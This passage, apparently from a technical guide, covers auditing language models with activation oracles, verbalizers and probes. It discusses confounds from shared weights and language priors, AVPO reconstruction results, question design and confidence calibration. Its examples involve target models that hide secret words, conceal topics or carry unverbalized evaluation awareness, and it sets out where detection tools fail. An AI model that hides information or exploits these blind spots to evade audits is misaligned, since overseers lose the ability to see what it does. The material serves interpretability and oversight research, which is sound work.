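A claim that passes these tests still needs support from a method that does not write text. Researchers who study vision-language models train probes to find out what information an encoder keeps, and an auditor can train one to predict the forced answer from the same activations. The probe may predict it as well as the verbalizer does. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. A verbalizer is more useful for open questions, where there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

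Probes can catch false claims that do little damage to the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, choosing the replacement that lowered this score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. In a small model trained to keep the relevant words readable, a probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95. In the same model without that training, the probe's AUC was 0.51, close to chance. Auditors can therefore rely on a probe only for information that it has been shown to read reliably on cases with known answers.

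Probes also go out of date. In Dingeto's experiments, their performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training of the target, although the model still encoded the information. An auditor who tests successive versions of a model has to refit or realign the probe for each one.

Even a reliable probe shows only that the activation contains the information. To find out whether the target uses that information, the auditor has to change it and see whether the target's behaviour changes. In Dingeto's small model, altering the activations that held the readable words barely changed the model's behaviour. When Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector with another's, the target's answers shifted towards those that fit the new concept.

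Changing the input is often easier. After Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". Claude still answered in Russian, which supported explanations that had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. But edits do not always have the intended effect. When the MATS researchers altered a target's earlier reasoning, the target often no longer changed course, or changed course for an unrelated reason. The auditor therefore needs to confirm that the target has changed as planned before blaming the verbalizer for missing the change.

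### What does not carry over

The swap can be used on activations almost unchanged, because it requires no knowledge of what an activation contains. Expert reading can't be used, because nobody can look at an activation and settle a dispute about its description, as a radiologist can with a scan and its report. Nobody can list everything in an activation either, so an auditor can test only for particular omissions, whereas captioning researchers can count how many of the objects in a photograph a caption mentions.

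A second difference is that the target computed the signal from text. Unlike a photograph, which contains details that no accompanying text records, an activation is fully determined by the input text and the target's weights, so anyone with both could recompute it. Whether information is privileged therefore depends on the reader. A person may be unable to tell from the text which option the target will choose, while a copy of the target could compute the same choice from it. An audit report should state which reader served as the baseline and how it was trained.

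Verbalizers and targets also often share weights, so a verbalizer's prior alone can produce the right answer. A report generator's prior comes from other patients and has no special connection to the scan. A verbalizer that began as a copy of the target has much of the same knowledge and many of the same errors. In the exam audit, it might name the target's wrong option because it would choose that option itself. Conflict cases would not expose this, but the run without activations would. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the two models answer differently on their own. If the verbalizer's answer moves towards the target's when it receives the activations, that is good evidence that it is reading them.

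Shared weights can also hide the behaviour an auditor is looking for. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...*, researchers trained oracles from models that already had an unusual behaviour, and these oracles rarely identified it. Starting from a copy of the model without the behaviour would help, but the researchers point out that one may not exist, because some behaviours emerge during the first stage of training.

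An unrelated model could serve as the verbalizer, though it can be much less accurate. When Li and colleagues used the LatentQA method to train Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral named a country's currency correctly 0% of the time, compared with 79% when Llama read its own.

The last difference is that an auditor cannot check most claims about the target's processing. There is no reason to expect these claims to be true as often as the checkable ones. For example, a report generator can describe visible findings accurately and still invent every comparison with an earlier scan.

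### Writing out the recovered text first

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, an auditor cannot tell whether the oracle misread the activation or read it correctly but answered badly. AVPO, which Zhao and colleagues presented in September 2026, separates these steps by writing out the recovered text before a second model answers. One test request was about whether to take a new herb that an unaccredited practitioner was promoting online. An early version of AVPO recovered a question about a supplement called NeuroBoost. An auditor can see this invented name before the second model answers.

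The first stage begins with ordinary training to reproduce the input. The researchers then sample eight reconstructions of each text and use direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. The gist counts for 35% of the score, a detail for 35%, and matching names and numbers for 30%. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", there is one match and five mentions across the two texts, so the F1 for names and numbers is 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

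Repeating this training for four or five rounds produced large gains but also introduced a new fault. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from a different family, reading the activations of two larger target models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Mistral-Small-24B, before DPO | Mistral-Small-24B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about the text | 38.9 | 62.4 | 41.1 | 63.8 |
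| Questions answered | 96.5% | 88.9% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| Highly repetitive reconstructions | 1.5% | 36.6% | 0.5% | 30.3% |
| Average length in words | 29 | 48 | 28 | 49 |

The best competing verbalizers scored 49.2 and 51.6. A reconstruction counts as highly repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats. Different inputs almost never produced identical reconstructions, so the system had not collapsed into stock text, but repetition had made a third of its output tiresome to read and harder to check.

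The gains may be somewhat inflated, because AVPO could have learned to produce text that leads to answers that Qwen3-32B marks highly. That model both answered the questions and marked the answers, in training and in the main test. But the improvement also appeared when a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marked how well the systems identified the intent of harmful requests. With Llama reading its own activations, AVPO's score on that test rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

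The second stage can bring the language prior back because the researchers told the answering model to always give its best guess and never reply that the text lacked the answer. This makes scores easier to compare, but an auditor should allow "not stated" as an answer.

### Questions that do not supply the answer

Oracles, unlike AVPO's first stage, need a question, and its wording can supply much of the answer. The MATS researchers give the example of asking whether the target is hiding information about organ harvesting. The question names the topic, so a "yes" may come from the oracle's own knowledge of what Chinese models avoid. An auditor can start with an open question such as "What is the model thinking about?", which gives the oracle less information, and only then ask about a specific suspicion. The auditor can also ask that specific question about activations from harmless conversations.

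If the auditor has to offer a choice between two answers, they can ask the question with the options in each order and average the results, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. That study also repeats its question with and without an instruction to answer with one of the two words.

Open questions can also lower accuracy. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, four oracles had to name a target's secret word. Almost every wrong free-text answer was outside the 20 possible words. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password", often repeating a word from the question, or wrote nothing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the 20 words, accuracy rose for every oracle.

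This forced choice is safe from language priors because all 20 words are of the same kind and the prompt is identical whichever word the target has learned. An oracle without activations could be right only one time in 20. If an auditor instead listed a suspected goal beside 19 absurd ones, an oracle could pick the suspected goal just because it is the most plausible.

### How far to trust a confident answer

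The same study tested whether an oracle's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. The three ways of measuring confidence were asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed, and using the probability of the winning word in the forced choice. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle. The last three columns give the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence.

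| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong. For a target hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while the agreement rate was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

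A good ranking lets the auditor keep only the best answers. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy on their secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

The agreement rate can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time. With standard sampling, the agreement rates were off by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Adjusting the randomness of the sampling reduced the error, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose the setting. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples, so they can use agreement only to decide which answers to investigate first.

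Agreement across samples can also come from the prior. The MATS oracle that gave "10" and "12" for every sum might well have repeated them in sample after sample. The secret-word task penalizes a fixed guess, which is wrong for 19 targets out of 20, but in an ordinary audit such a guess may be plausible and often correct. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens may also come from the prior. The auditor should also measure agreement after swapping in activations from other cases, and give little weight to an answer that remains just as stable.
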